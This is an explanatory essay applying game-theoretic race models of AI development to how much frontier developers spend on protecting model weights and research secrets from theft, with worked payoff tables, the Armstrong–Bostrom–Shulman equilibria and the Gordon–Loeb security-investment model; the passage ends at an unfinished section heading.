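# Race models of AI development applied to security spending

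## What does a developer give up when it spends on security?

Race models of AI development use game theory to describe several developers competing to be first with a powerful AI system. Each developer decides how much care to take, and taking care slows it down. Researchers built these models with accidents in mind, where a company hurries, skimps on testing and releases something that does great harm. Protecting an AI model against theft is another precaution that takes time, and the companies with the most capable AI models now expect thieves who work for foreign governments. Whether race models apply to this precaution depends on what a developer gives up to take it.

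Safety work aims to prevent harm that an AI model itself does, for instance by acting against the wishes of the people who run it. Security work protects the model, the code around it and the research secrets used to make it from theft and tampering.

### What there is to steal

The AI models behind services such as ChatGPT and Claude consist mostly of numbers. During training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through the model and gradually adjusts the numbers until the output is good. The finished numbers are called the model weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. A model with a trillion weights takes up a few terabytes, according to the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, so it can fit on a desktop hard drive.

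Training a model costs far more than running it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the nonprofit research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while a finished model can process a thousand tokens, or about 750 words, for less than half a cent. A thief who copies the weights needs computers to run the model and also its architecture, the plan of how the weights fit together, but may be able to work out the architecture from the weights. The thief gets everything else that went into the model without paying for it. A company that sells access to its model can also watch for misuse and cut a customer off, but it can't do this with a copy on somebody else's server.

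The financial incentive to steal a model has since grown. In 2025, Brundage expected that single training runs would soon cost more than Stuxnet, the computer attack on Iran's uranium enrichment plant, which reportedly cost around a billion dollars. Once a model costs more to train than the most elaborate known cyberattack cost to carry out, a government that wants the model has a financial reason to consider stealing it.

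It is harder to estimate how much time a stolen copy would save a competitor, because nobody has published a case of a rival taking a leading model's weights and using them to race. The nearest evidence concerns distillation, in which one company trains its own model on the answers of another company's model. In a joint cybersecurity advisory of September 2026, three US agencies (the NSA, CISA and FBI) accused six Chinese developers of doing this on a large scale since at least late 2024, and concluded that it significantly shortened their development and lowered their training costs. Distillation produces an imitation that is usually weaker than the original, so a true copy should help a competitor at least as much. However, the agencies are not neutral, and Brundage thinks people sometimes overstate what distillation achieves.

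Developers also have secrets other than model weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the techniques and know-how that make one company's training work better than another's. Such an insight can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen, and its loss can erode a technological lead even if the weights are never stolen. Weights are easier to guard because they are large, they are kept in known places, and few people need to handle them directly.

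### Who might steal it

Money spent against one kind of attack does little against another, and RAND lists 38 ways to get at a developer's weights. Attackers can exploit out-of-date software or stolen passwords, but they can also bribe an employee, tamper with equipment before it arrives or break in with guns. A USB cable that sells for $180 gives its owner full remote control of a device. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that Anthropic, in the filing for its stock market listing, said people seeking jobs under false identities had targeted it.

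Because attackers differ so much in what they can do, RAND sorts security by the strongest attacker that a system can probably withstand. There are five security levels, abbreviated SL:

- SL1 stops amateurs, including hobbyists and more experienced hackers who try the same trick on everyone.
- SL2 stops most professionals who are looking for an easy target and will put in only moderate effort.
- SL3 stops criminal syndicates, industrial spies and the developer's own disgruntled employees.
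- SL4 stops most routine operations by the leading state hacking groups, of the sort that the top countries can run more than a hundred times a year.
- SL5 could plausibly stop most of the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed fundamentally about the top two levels, SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

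OpenAI and Anthropic both stand at or just below level 3, according to assessments that the Financial Times described in December 2026 (summarised in Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Anthropic disputes the newspaper's characterisation of them and says that RAND made them without access to the company's internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). But in its own risk report of August 2026, Anthropic places state attackers with novel methods "out of scope" for its current safeguards and asserts that no frontier developer (a company building the most capable models of the day) can hold them off.

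At that level of protection, attackers other than states are also a worry. In September 2026, CBS News reported in *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* that researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, had broken into OpenAI.

### Money and speed

Part of the cost of security is money. Constantin writes that OpenAI hired an FBI veteran of nearly 24 years to run its corporate security in 2025 and has reportedly recruited from the CIA as well. Guards at a data centre are the simplest case, because the company pays their salaries but their work doesn't slow down a researcher in an office across town.

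Other measures slow the developer's research and product development. Suppose a company lets only thirty people access the weights. An engineer outside that group who has an idea for improving the model can no longer try it the same afternoon. She has to explain the experiment to someone with access, wait until that person is free, and come back the next day with her next question, a delay that doesn't appear on any invoice. Some of the experts RAND consulted insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a developer cuts access to the low tens of people, while others found such a cut unnecessary or unjustified.

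Brundage considers slower progress the larger of the two drawbacks. When fewer people have access, fewer can contribute, and if a company also limits what its staff may know about one another's work, fewer people examine each research problem. Restrictions can also annoy researchers, who can leave for a competitor. Developers already accept some of these drawbacks. Meta's Superintelligence Lab occupies a building that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need advance approval to visit, according to Constantin.

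Higher security levels tend to slow a developer down more. RAND describes SL4 as requiring significantly more compromises on productivity and convenience than the levels below it. At SL5, the weights sit on a network with no outside connection, except where the company needs them to serve customers, and engineers may not plug an outside device into that network even to fix a critical fault. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Institute for Security and Technology therefore treats the problem as how to reach SL5 while maintaining productivity and national competitiveness.

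Some security measures don't slow people down. Single sign-on, which lets staff use one well-protected login for everything, is both safer and quicker than a separate password for each service. Restricting access to a model's weights also slows researchers less if they can still query and adjust the model through software that doesn't expose the weights. Brundage notes that almost all uses of a model, even by the developer's own researchers, need no more than this. Estimates of the slowdown that remains after such improvements vary widely.

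The money spent on security matters little to a rich company. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic's Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* reports that Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single funding round, at a valuation of $965 billion. A hypothetical security budget of $1 billion would be about 1.5 per cent of that round. Money spent on guards can't be spent on computer chips, so security spending can slow development. The expense and the lost speed are much the same thing at a start-up that is running out of cash, but they are distinct at a company with tens of billions to spend.

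Rivals also affect the losses of money and time differently. A guard's salary is the same whether the nearest competitor is a week or five years behind, but the harm from a month's delay depends almost entirely on that gap. A developer with no competitor gets its revenue a month late, whereas one with a competitor three weeks behind loses first place. Brundage estimated that no company in 2025 was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in the main line of AI work, and he thought a measure that halved a company's pace would be untenable for it. The risk of delay therefore makes each developer's security depend on what the others are doing, while the expense does so only for a developer that is short of money.

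### A game with two developers

In economics, a game is a situation in which several parties each make a choice and each party's result depends on all of their choices. A contest is a game over a prize, in which some advantage (here, speed) raises a player's chance of winning. The following contest is small enough to work out by hand, and its numbers are illustrative.

In this example, developers A and B start level. The first to finish gets 100 points and the other gets nothing, so the reward (the gain from winning rather than losing) is 100. Each chooses strong or weak security. They are equally likely to win if they choose the same level, but otherwise the one with strong security is slower and wins only a quarter of the time. Strong security prevents all theft, while a developer with weak security has a 30 per cent chance of losing 50 points to theft, an average loss of 15. The table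 gives the average result for each developer.

| | B picks strong security | B picks weak security |
|---|---|---|
| A picks strong security | A 50, B 50 | A 25, B 60 |
| A picks weak security | A 60, B 25 | A 35, B 35 |

If B picks strong security, A gets 50 points for strong security and 60 for weak. If B picks weak security, A gets 25 points for strong and 35 for weak. So A does better with weak security whatever B picks, and the same is true for B. Both therefore pick weak security and get 35 points each. This is an equilibrium because neither developer can gain by changing only its own choice. But both would prefer the top left corner, where they both pick strong security and get 50 points each.

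If strong security costs 5 points in money but does not slow development, each developer's chance of winning stays at one half, whatever either of them picks. A then chooses strong security because 5 points is less than the 15 points it would otherwise expect to lose from theft. A can decide this without knowing anything about B, and B reasons the same way, so the race continues without affecting either developer's choice of security.

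Even when security costs only money, a developer may buy too little of it, because part of the harm from a theft falls on others. This part is the external loss, and it exists even without a race. Say that each theft harms outsiders by 100 points, or 30 on average, and that guards now cost 20. The developer will not hire them because they save it only 15, even though they would save everyone together 45. A monopolist would make the same choice. Brundage describes an extreme case in which hackers rob a company and the public never finds out, so users and national security suffer while the company bears none of the harm. In remarks to the Financial Times that Mehta quotes, Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said that developers could do much more and "should frankly be required to". If security also slows development, the problem gets worse, because a developer that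 already ignores the harm to outsiders also fears falling behind.

The example counts theft only as a loss to the victim, although a real thief may be a competitor in the race. It also assumes that neither developer has a lead, which is how far the front developer is ahead of the next before either spends anything on precautions.

A full race model replaces these invented numbers with symbols, so that one can change a single quantity and work out how the equilibrium shifts. Three changes bear most directly on security spending: adding rivals, giving one developer a lead, and changing the reward. The first can show whether a third rival, or a tenth, makes the others guard their weights less. The second can show whether A, starting some months ahead, spends that time on security or keeps its lead. As for the third, cutting the reward in the table from 100 to 40 makes both developers pick strong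 security, because the careful one then gives up 10 points of expected winnings to avoid 15 points of expected loss. With a bigger reward, a developer loses more by delaying, but what a thief could take may also be worth more.

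## Why does a race push precautions below what every developer would prefer?

In the two-developer example, A and B each got 35 points when each could have had 50. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found the same kind of trap with any number of developers and any degree of precaution. Later race models build on theirs. The precautions in their model are against accidents.

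### The rules of the race

In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability represents its talent, money and other resources, and is equally likely to be any number between 0 and µ. Each team chooses a level of precaution, s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Its score is its capability minus its precaution, and the team with the highest score wins.

Suppose one team has a capability of 0.8 and a precaution level of 0.5, so it scores 0.3. A weaker team with a capability of 0.6 can beat it with a precaution level of only 0.2, for a score of 0.4.

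The winner's AI works safely with probability s, the winner's own level of precaution, and otherwise causes a disaster. The weaker team in the example wins the race but has only a 20 per cent chance of avoiding disaster.

A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival does. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0. The variable e is enmity, or how bad a rival's success is for a team. When e = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

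The size of µ determines how much a team can improve its chance of winning by cutting precautions. Dropping every precaution adds at most 1 to a team's score. If µ is 10, the teams' capabilities usually differ by more than that, so the cut usually doesn't change who wins. If µ is 0.1, even a modest cut outweighs any difference in capability.

How much precaution the teams take in equilibrium depends on what they know about one another, and Armstrong and colleagues worked out three cases.

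### When nobody knows any capability

Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to the case in which a team doesn't know its own capability, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was or which route would lead to a solution.

No team knows anything that sets it apart, so in equilibrium all of them choose the same precaution level s and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its precaution by a tiny amount ε, its score rises by ε. Because capabilities are spread evenly over a range of length µ, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. A winner gets s on average and a loser gets (1 − e)s, a difference of se. The higher chance of winning therefore adds ε × se/µ to the team's expected payoff.

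The cut also has a cost. If the team would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/n, its project is now less likely to succeed by ε. The average cost is ε/n. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal, so se/µ = 1/n, and

s = µ/(en), or 1 if this comes to more than 1.

With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, the formula gives a precaution of 0.5. If both teams were at 0.8, one could cut by 0.01 and gain 0.008 while losing 0.005, so it would cut. If both were at 0.3, the same cut would gain only 0.003 and still lose 0.005, so a team would do better to add precaution. Precaution doesn't fall to zero because there is little point in winning a race that will probably end in disaster. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach the equilibrium in small steps, each trimming its precautions in response to the others.

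The number of teams matters because cutting precautions hurts a team only when it would have won anyway. With five teams this happens a fifth of the time, compared with half the time with two, but the cut still raises the team's chance of winning by ε/µ.

### When each team knows only its own capability

A team that knows its own capability, x, can adjust its precaution to it. A strong team will probably win and so bear the consequences of any cut it makes. A weak team wins only if all its rivals are weaker, so it can cut deeply with little expected loss. A team with capability x wins with probability (x/µ)ⁿ⁻¹, so its expected loss from a cut of ε is ε(x/µ)ⁿ⁻¹.

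The gain from a cut depends on how tightly the scores are packed. Stronger teams take more precaution, which uses up part of their advantage, so scores lie closer together than capabilities do. If precaution rises by half a point for each point of capability, then a cut of 0.01 carries a team past rivals with up to 0.02 more capability. More generally, if precaution rises by k for each point of capability, a cut of ε carries the team past rivals with up to ε/(1 − k) more. Its chance of winning then rises by

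ε(n − 1)xⁿ⁻² / ((1 − k)µⁿ⁻¹).

Multiplying this by the reward, se, and setting the result equal to the cost leaves se(n − 1) = x(1 − k) once the common factors cancel. If precaution is proportional to capability, so that s = kx, then k must be 1/(en − e + 1). The equilibrium is

s = x/(en − e + 1), or 1 if this comes to more than 1.

With two teams and e = 1, each team sets its precaution level at half its capability. A team with capability 0.9 sets it at 0.45, and a team with capability 0.4 sets it at 0.2.

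### When all capabilities are public

If everyone knows every capability, a team knows exactly what score it needs to win. The leader wants as much precaution as it can take without making it worthwhile for the runner-up to overtake. With a lead of Δ (delta) in capability, it takes

s = Δ/e, or 1 if this comes to more than 1.

Suppose e = 0.5, the leader's capability is 0.8 and the runner-up's is 0.6. The lead is 0.2, so the leader takes 0.4 of precaution and scores 0.4. To beat that score, the runner-up would have to take less than 0.2 of precaution, and its victory would be worth less than 0.2. If it lets the leader win, it gets half of 0.4, which is 0.2, so it has no reason to undercut the leader.

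If the leader took a precaution of 0.5 instead, its score would drop to 0.3. The runner-up would then overtake it, because winning with a precaution just below 0.3 would give it a payoff of nearly 0.3, compared with 0.25 for losing. In general, if the leader takes precaution s, the runner-up has to go down to s − Δ to win. Its payoff is then s − Δ, while losing gives it (1 − e)s. The two payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e.

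The runner-up doesn't take full precaution either, even though it loses. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) generalised the model to races decided partly by luck. They also give the runner-up's precaution in a race without luck as (1 − e)Δ/e, or 0.2 in the example. Both teams then score 0.4, and the leader wins the tie. The leader can't take more precaution without losing the race, and it gains nothing by taking less. At e = 1, the runner-up takes no precaution, since a rival's success is worth no more to it than a disaster.

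### The same team wins anyway

The most capable team wins in all three cases. If nobody knows any team's capability, precaution lowers every team's score by the same amount. If each team knows only its own capability, stronger teams give up some of their advantage to precaution, but never all of it. If all capabilities are public, the leader takes only as much precaution as it can while staying ahead. The same team would have won if everyone had taken full precaution, so the teams risk disaster without changing who wins.

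Every team is worse off than if all took full precaution. In the example with public capabilities, the leader gets 0.4 on average and the runner-up gets 0.2. With full precaution, they would get 1 and 0.5. If nobody knows any capability, and µ and e are both 1, each of two teams wins half the time and succeeds in half of those cases, for an average of 0.25. With full precaution, each would get 0.5.

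Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, used the model to study a pledge by developers to give away very large profits. They put the conflict between private and common interest in one formula. Averaged over all possible capabilities, a team's payoff is the winner's expected precaution multiplied by

1/n + (1 − e)(n − 1)/n.

This second factor doesn't depend on precaution, so before the race every team would prefer as much precaution as possible, provided that the others take it too. But no team can bring this about alone. Suppose two teams know nothing about their capabilities, both take full precaution, and µ and e are both 1. Either team can then cut its precaution by 0.01 and gain about 0.01 from extra victories while losing only 0.005 from extra disasters.

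*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the same pattern among AI companies. One company reduces its safety testing to get ahead, the others follow, and they all end up with less safety than they want and in much the same positions in the race as before. Rivalry for first place may not be the only cause. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, adds that each company bears only part of the danger its own speed creates.

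### How often the race ends in disaster

The risk of disaster is 1 minus the winner's average precaution. When no developer knows any developer's capability, including its own, the risk is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en.

When each team knows its own capability, the winner is the strongest of n teams, and its capability is nµ/(n + 1) on average. The risk is therefore

1 − nµ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)),

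as long as µ is too small for any team to reach full precaution.

When everything is public, the average lead is µ/(n + 1), and the risk is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) if µ is no larger than e. If µ is larger than e, some leads can be larger than full precaution requires. The leader can't take more than full precaution, so this formula overstates precaution in these cases, and the correct risk is higher by (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ).

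The table gives the risk for µ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

These risks are high because, when µ = 1, a team can make up for even the largest possible gap in capability by dropping its precautions. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 3, the risks fall to 0, 0.15 and 0.30. Nobody has measured µ for AI development, so the levels are not forecasts, and the comparisons between cases are more useful.

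### Why more information can raise the risk

In every row of the table, the risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues found this surprising, and it holds for all values of n, e and µ in their model, apart from ties at the extremes.

When teams learn their own capabilities, weak teams become more reckless, but strong teams don't become more careful to offset this. Even a team with the highest possible capability, x = µ, takes only µ/(en − e + 1) in precaution, which is never more than the µ/(en) it would take without knowing its capability, because e is at most 1. This is because teams' scores move closer together when stronger teams use some of their advantage for precaution, so any team can overtake more rivals with the same small cut in precaution.

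When capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races. If e = 1 and the lead is 0.05, the leader takes precaution of only 0.05, and the chance of disaster is 95 per cent. A leader that didn't know how close its rival was would have no reason to cut precaution that far. But a leader that can see it is far ahead can be careful and still win. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 0.5, the lead exceeds 0.5 in a quarter of all races, and the leader then takes full precaution. This is why publishing capabilities lowers the risk from 0.56 to 0.42 in the third row of the table.

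If capability matters more, private knowledge becomes safer than public knowledge. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. For large µ, the risk therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/µⁿ. When capabilities are public, a single close rival is enough to make the leader take risks, so the risk shrinks only in proportion to 1/µ. This is why the risk at µ = 3 is 0.15 with private knowledge and 0.30 with public knowledge. Emery-Xu and colleagues found the same two opposing effects, but in their model public information is safer once luck plays a large enough part in who wins.

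A bigger problem for the result is that the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their precautions once and never react to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time. Each may hold back because it knows that the other would match its speed and that a disaster would end the profits of both. This works only if each firm soon notices what its rival is doing. More openness about capabilities makes restraint easier in their model, because a firm that can hide its progress for some months can build a lasting lead before the other responds.

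AI companies release new models several times a year and watch one another closely, which is more like Fudenberg and Koh's game than a single choice. The warning about information therefore seems the least robust of Armstrong and colleagues' results. The trap doesn't depend on that warning, because teams cut their precautions in all three information cases unless µ or the lead is large compared with enmity.

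### Assumptions behind the result

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) say in the journal version of *Racing to the precipice* that their practical conclusions apply only if the results hold in more realistic models. Those results depend mostly on three assumptions.

The model assumes that each 0.1 of precaution slows a team by the same amount, taking 0.1 off its score, whether it is the first 0.1 or the last. In practice, some precautions, such as single sign-on or guards at a data centre, don't slow a team down, so rivalry gives it no reason to drop them. If the first half of all possible precautions were like this, no team would go below 0.5, however fierce the competition. The model is therefore about the precautions that do slow a developer down.

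Armstrong and colleagues also assume that only the winner's precaution matters. A careless losing team harms no one, because it never finishes its AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues count the loser's precaution too, because a team may run dangerous tests before the race is over. If both teams' precautions count equally, nobody knows any team's capability, µ and e are both 1, and luck plays no part, their formula gives a precaution of 0.25 instead of 0.5. Cutting corners now lowers the safety of a team's own project by only half as much, so the team cuts more. Armstrong and colleagues' assumption therefore makes the race look safer than it would be if losers could also cause disasters.

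Finally, a disaster is equally bad for all teams, including the one that causes it, which stops them from dropping their precautions altogether. How careful they are also depends on how bad a disaster is compared with losing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose either to pause or to race with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. When the states are almost level and neither fears catastrophe much, both race, as Armstrong and colleagues would predict. When catastrophe is bad enough compared with losing, each state pauses out of self-interest.

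Armstrong and colleagues' model can express the same idea through low enmity. If, compared with winning, a disaster is ten times as bad as losing to a rival, then enmity (e) is 0.1, and a lead of only 0.1 is enough for full precaution. But Roussel and colleagues also found a middle range with two equilibria. In that range, both states pause if each trusts the other to pause, and both race if they don't. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a single level of precaution for each set of values, so trust plays no such part. Their model also doesn't let any team profit from another's disaster, because a disaster leaves every team with a payoff of 0.

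## What changes when the feared event is theft rather than an accident?

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a disaster is as bad for the team that causes it as for its rivals. A theft may do its victim much less harm. If a foreign intelligence service copies a company's model weights, the company still has its own copy, its customers and its place in the race.

### Who bears the loss

The company's loss depends mostly on what the thief does with the copy. An intelligence service that uses a stolen model for its own spying takes no customers, whereas a competitor might take many. Townsend (2026) reports in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* that the companies US agencies accused of distillation are themselves AI developers. A government could also pass stolen weights to AI companies in its own country, which would then compete with the victim.

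Share prices give a rough idea of what thefts cost their victims. The US Council of Economic Advisers, in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), studied 290 cyberattacks and data breaches at 186 mostly large companies between 2000 and 2017. In the week after the news broke, the average company lost 0.8 per cent of its value relative to the market. The loss was 6.32 per cent for espionage and stolen intellectual property, 1.11 per cent for attacks that headlines linked to a foreign state, and 0.56 per cent for leaked data such as customers' personal details. At Anthropic's valuation of $965 billion, losses of 6.32 and 1.11 per cent would be about $61 billion and $11 billion. But the intellectual property figure rests on only five cases, and all the figures leave out thefts that never became news.

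The council thinks leaks of personal data cost companies little because they mainly harm the customers and employees whose data is exposed. Stolen AI models could harm outsiders far more. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), thieves would not face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that now lead AI companies to release their models safely.

The theft of research secrets can also harm outsiders. In December 2026, the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies threaten the encryption that protects the world's data. Faisal writes that an adversary who stole these discoveries could in theory read large amounts of sensitive Western data. The agency says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. The people and institutions whose data is at risk have no say in how well an AI company guards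 its research.

### A thief can rob the losers too

In Armstrong and colleagues' accident model, only the winner's precautions matter, but a thief can target any developer. If the leading companies are only a few months apart, as Brundage estimated for 2025, the second-best model is worth nearly as much to a thief as the best. Weak security at a losing developer can therefore do great harm.

A theft can also happen during the race and change who wins, whereas the disaster in the accident model comes only after somebody has won. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), even operations less ambitious than stealing the weights could erase a substantial part of a developer's lead.

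Everyone would notice a disaster of that kind, but a theft may never become known. According to the Council of Economic Advisers, companies often fail to notice break-ins by states and may never discover the theft of their intellectual property. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of stolen model weights as of December 2025. Perhaps no weights had been stolen, or perhaps the victims had not noticed or had not disclosed the theft.

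A company that never discovers a theft avoids the lawsuits and the embarrassment. It still loses any customers who move to a cheaper copy, though it may not know why they left. It also doesn't learn that its defences failed, so it has less reason to improve them.

### What a company would spend without a race

Security has a private return, because a developer that prevents the theft of its weights also keeps the profits from them. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) presents the best-known model of how much a company should spend for this reason. The model covers a single company protecting one set of information and does not include a race.

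Someone attacks the company with probability t. If the company spends nothing more on security, the attack succeeds with probability v, which Gordon and Loeb call the vulnerability. A successful attack costs the company λ. Gordon and Loeb write L for tλ, so the expected loss is vL. Spending m lowers the attack's chance of success from v to S(m). Every extra dollar helps, but less than the dollar before it, and no amount of money makes the information perfectly safe.

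The net benefit of spending m is

(v − S(m))L − m.

The company should keep spending as long as an extra dollar cuts the expected loss by more than a dollar. It should stop when −S′(m)L = 1, where S′(m) is the rate at which S changes with spending.

Gordon and Loeb tried v/(αm + 1)ᵝ as one form of S, where α and β measure how well the spending works. Suppose v is 0.5, L is $400,000, α is 0.00001 and β is 1. Without any spending, the expected loss is $200,000. The best amount to spend is $41,421, or about 21 per cent of that loss, which lowers an attack's chance of success only from 50 to 35 per cent. The company accepts the remaining risk because reducing it further would cost more than it saved.

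For this form and one other, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best amount to spend is never more than 1/e of the expected loss, or about 37 per cent. Here e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not the symbol for enmity. They left open whether the limit holds for every S that meets their assumptions. According to *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (Ebel and Mitra, 2022), Baryshnikov and Lelarge independently showed that it holds whenever S is log-convex, which means that each extra dollar removes no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. If the first million dollars halves the risk, the second million can at most halve it again.

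The 37 per cent comes from assuming that S is log-convex, which means the curve of ln S never falls below its tangents. The tangent at the best level of spending, m, gives ln v ≥ ln S − mS′/S. At that level S′ = −1/L, so m ≤ SL ln(v/S). If x is the fraction of the original risk that remains, S/v, the right-hand side equals vL × x ln(1/x). The largest possible value of x ln(1/x) is 1/e, or about 0.37, so m is at most about 37 per cent of vL.

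The limit fails for some other forms of S. Hausken found the first counterexamples, but they departed considerably from Gordon and Loeb's assumptions. *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, by Willemson, stays closer to them. In Willemson's example, S(m) = v(1 − m/b)ᵏ until spending reaches b, which removes the risk entirely. The best amount to spend can then be as much as ((k − 1)/k)ᵏ⁻¹ of the expected loss. This is 44 per cent when k = 3 and approaches 50 per cent as k falls towards 2. Willemson also showed how to change the end of the curve so that some risk always remains, as Gordon and Loeb require, without changing the best amount. Without their requirement that the curve's second derivative be continuous, k can fall towards 1 and the share approaches 100 per cent.

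The 37 per cent limit may well not hold for model weights. RAND lists 38 ways to get at them, and a company that blocks 37 may only have diverted a determined attacker to the last one. The final measure would then remove more of the risk than all the earlier ones combined. Gordon and Loeb also assume that new security has no fixed costs, but an isolated network requires heavy spending before it protects anything.

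The other form that Gordon and Loeb tried is v raised to the power αm + 1, under which very vulnerable information is extremely expensive to protect. With the same α and L as before, extra spending is worthwhile only when v is between about 0.1 and 0.7. A developer that expects a top state to breach it whatever precautions it takes could therefore have a sound commercial reason to spend nothing more against that state. Anthropic's choice to treat novel state attacks as out of scope may look like an example, but Faisal reports that the company also says it is investing heavily to be able to stop them.

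Gordon and Loeb did not intend their model for national assets or catastrophic losses. It assumes that a company cares only about average outcomes, but a company that a loss could ruin would sensibly spend more. The model also treats the threat as fixed. Ebel and Mitra found that the best defence is generally much more expensive when attackers weigh their own costs and gains.

Gordon and Loeb's model also leaves out speed, which is a more serious omission for an AI race. They mention that information on a computer buried in concrete thirty feet underground would be completely safe but completely inaccessible. Yet their formula includes only the money spent on security, not the work that security prevents, and it leaves out any advantage from moving first.

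### Putting theft into a race

The theft model that follows includes the slowdown that security causes in development, but leaves out the money spent on security to keep the effect of the race separate. The numbers are invented for illustration.

Several developers compete for a reward R that only the winner gets. Each chooses a security level z, the probability that it prevents the theft of its weights. Going from z = 0 to z = 1 multiplies a developer's odds of beating each rival by exp(−a), so a larger a means that security slows the developer more.

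If a is 1.2, exp(−a) is about 0.3. Two equal developers with no security have odds of 1 to 1. If one of them adopts complete security, its odds fall to 0.3 to 1, a 23 per cent chance of winning. In the earlier two-developer table, strong security cut the chance of winning to 25 per cent, which corresponds to an a of about 1.1.

If thieves get the winner's weights, the winner loses a share θ (theta) of its reward. A theft also costs any developer an amount D, such as legal bills and damage to its reputation, whether or not it wins. If p is a developer's chance of winning, its expected payoff is

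pR(1 − θ(1 − z)) − D(1 − z).

Suppose a developer raises z by a tiny amount ε. This lowers the logarithm of its odds by aε, and its chance of winning falls by ap(1 − p)ε. The expected cost is this drop multiplied by what a win is worth, R(1 − θ(1 − z)). In return, the developer is more likely to keep the whole reward if it wins and more likely to avoid D in any case, which is worth ε(pθR + D). At the best level of security, the cost and the gain are equal, so

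1 − θ(1 − z) = θ/(a(1 − p)) + D/(ap(1 − p)R).

Solving for z gives

z = 1/(a(1 − p)) − (1 − θ)/θ + D/(aθp(1 − p)R).

The developer chooses 0 if the result is below 0, and 1 if it is above 1. In equilibrium, the formula must hold for all developers at once, because each one's chance of winning depends on what the others choose.

A developer with no rivals has p = 1. Delay can't make it lose the race, so it chooses complete security if a theft would leave it any worse off. Any shortfall from complete security in the cases below therefore comes from the race.

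### Three equal developers

In the base case, a = 1.2, θ = 0.5 and D = 0, and three equal developers each win a third of the time. The first term of the formula is 1/(1.2 × 2/3) = 1.25 and the second is 1, so z = 0.25, which means each developer accepts a 75 per cent chance of theft.

Let R be 100 points. If a developer at z = 0.25 adds 0.01 to its security, it saves 0.17 points of expected reward from theft and loses 0.17 points through its lower chance of winning, so it has no reason to change. If all three developers were at z = 1, the last 0.01 of security would still save each one 0.17 points, but each would lose 0.27 points through its lower chance of winning, because a win is worth more when the winner keeps the whole reward.

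At z = 0.25, the winner keeps 62.5 points on average, so each developer expects 20.8. If all three chose complete security, each would still win a third of the time and would expect 33.3 points. But if only two choose complete security, the third does best by cutting its own to about 0.55. Its chance of winning rises to 46 per cent and its expected reward to 35.8, while the others' chances fall to 27 per cent each. They then have a reason to cut their security too.

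This is the same kind of trap as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a developer that wins without taking any precautions against accidents gets only a disaster. In the theft model, however, security can fall to zero, because a winner with no security still keeps a share 1 − θ of the reward. The table shows the effect of changing this share while everything else stays as in the base case.

| Share of reward lost to theft (θ) | Security chosen (z) | Expected reward of each developer |
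|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 33.3 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 26.7 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 20.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 20.8 |
| 0.6 | 0.58 | 25.0 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 33.3 |

The developers are worst off when a theft does moderate damage. When θ is about 0.44, each expects only 18.5 points, because a theft does harm but not enough to make anyone slow down. When θ is 0.8, the winner has so much to lose that all three choose complete security despite the race. Developers might therefore protect themselves better against a thief who competes for their customers than against one who only spies.

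A loss D that a developer suffers after every theft, whether or not it wins, has a stronger effect than losing part of the reward, which can happen only if the developer wins, a third of the time. In the base case, each point of D adds 0.075 to z, so a D of 10 points is enough to bring all three developers to complete security.

If D consists of fines and lost reputation, and only half of all thefts are discovered, a D of 10 has the effect of a D of 5. Each developer then chooses z = 0.625.

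### The loss to outsiders

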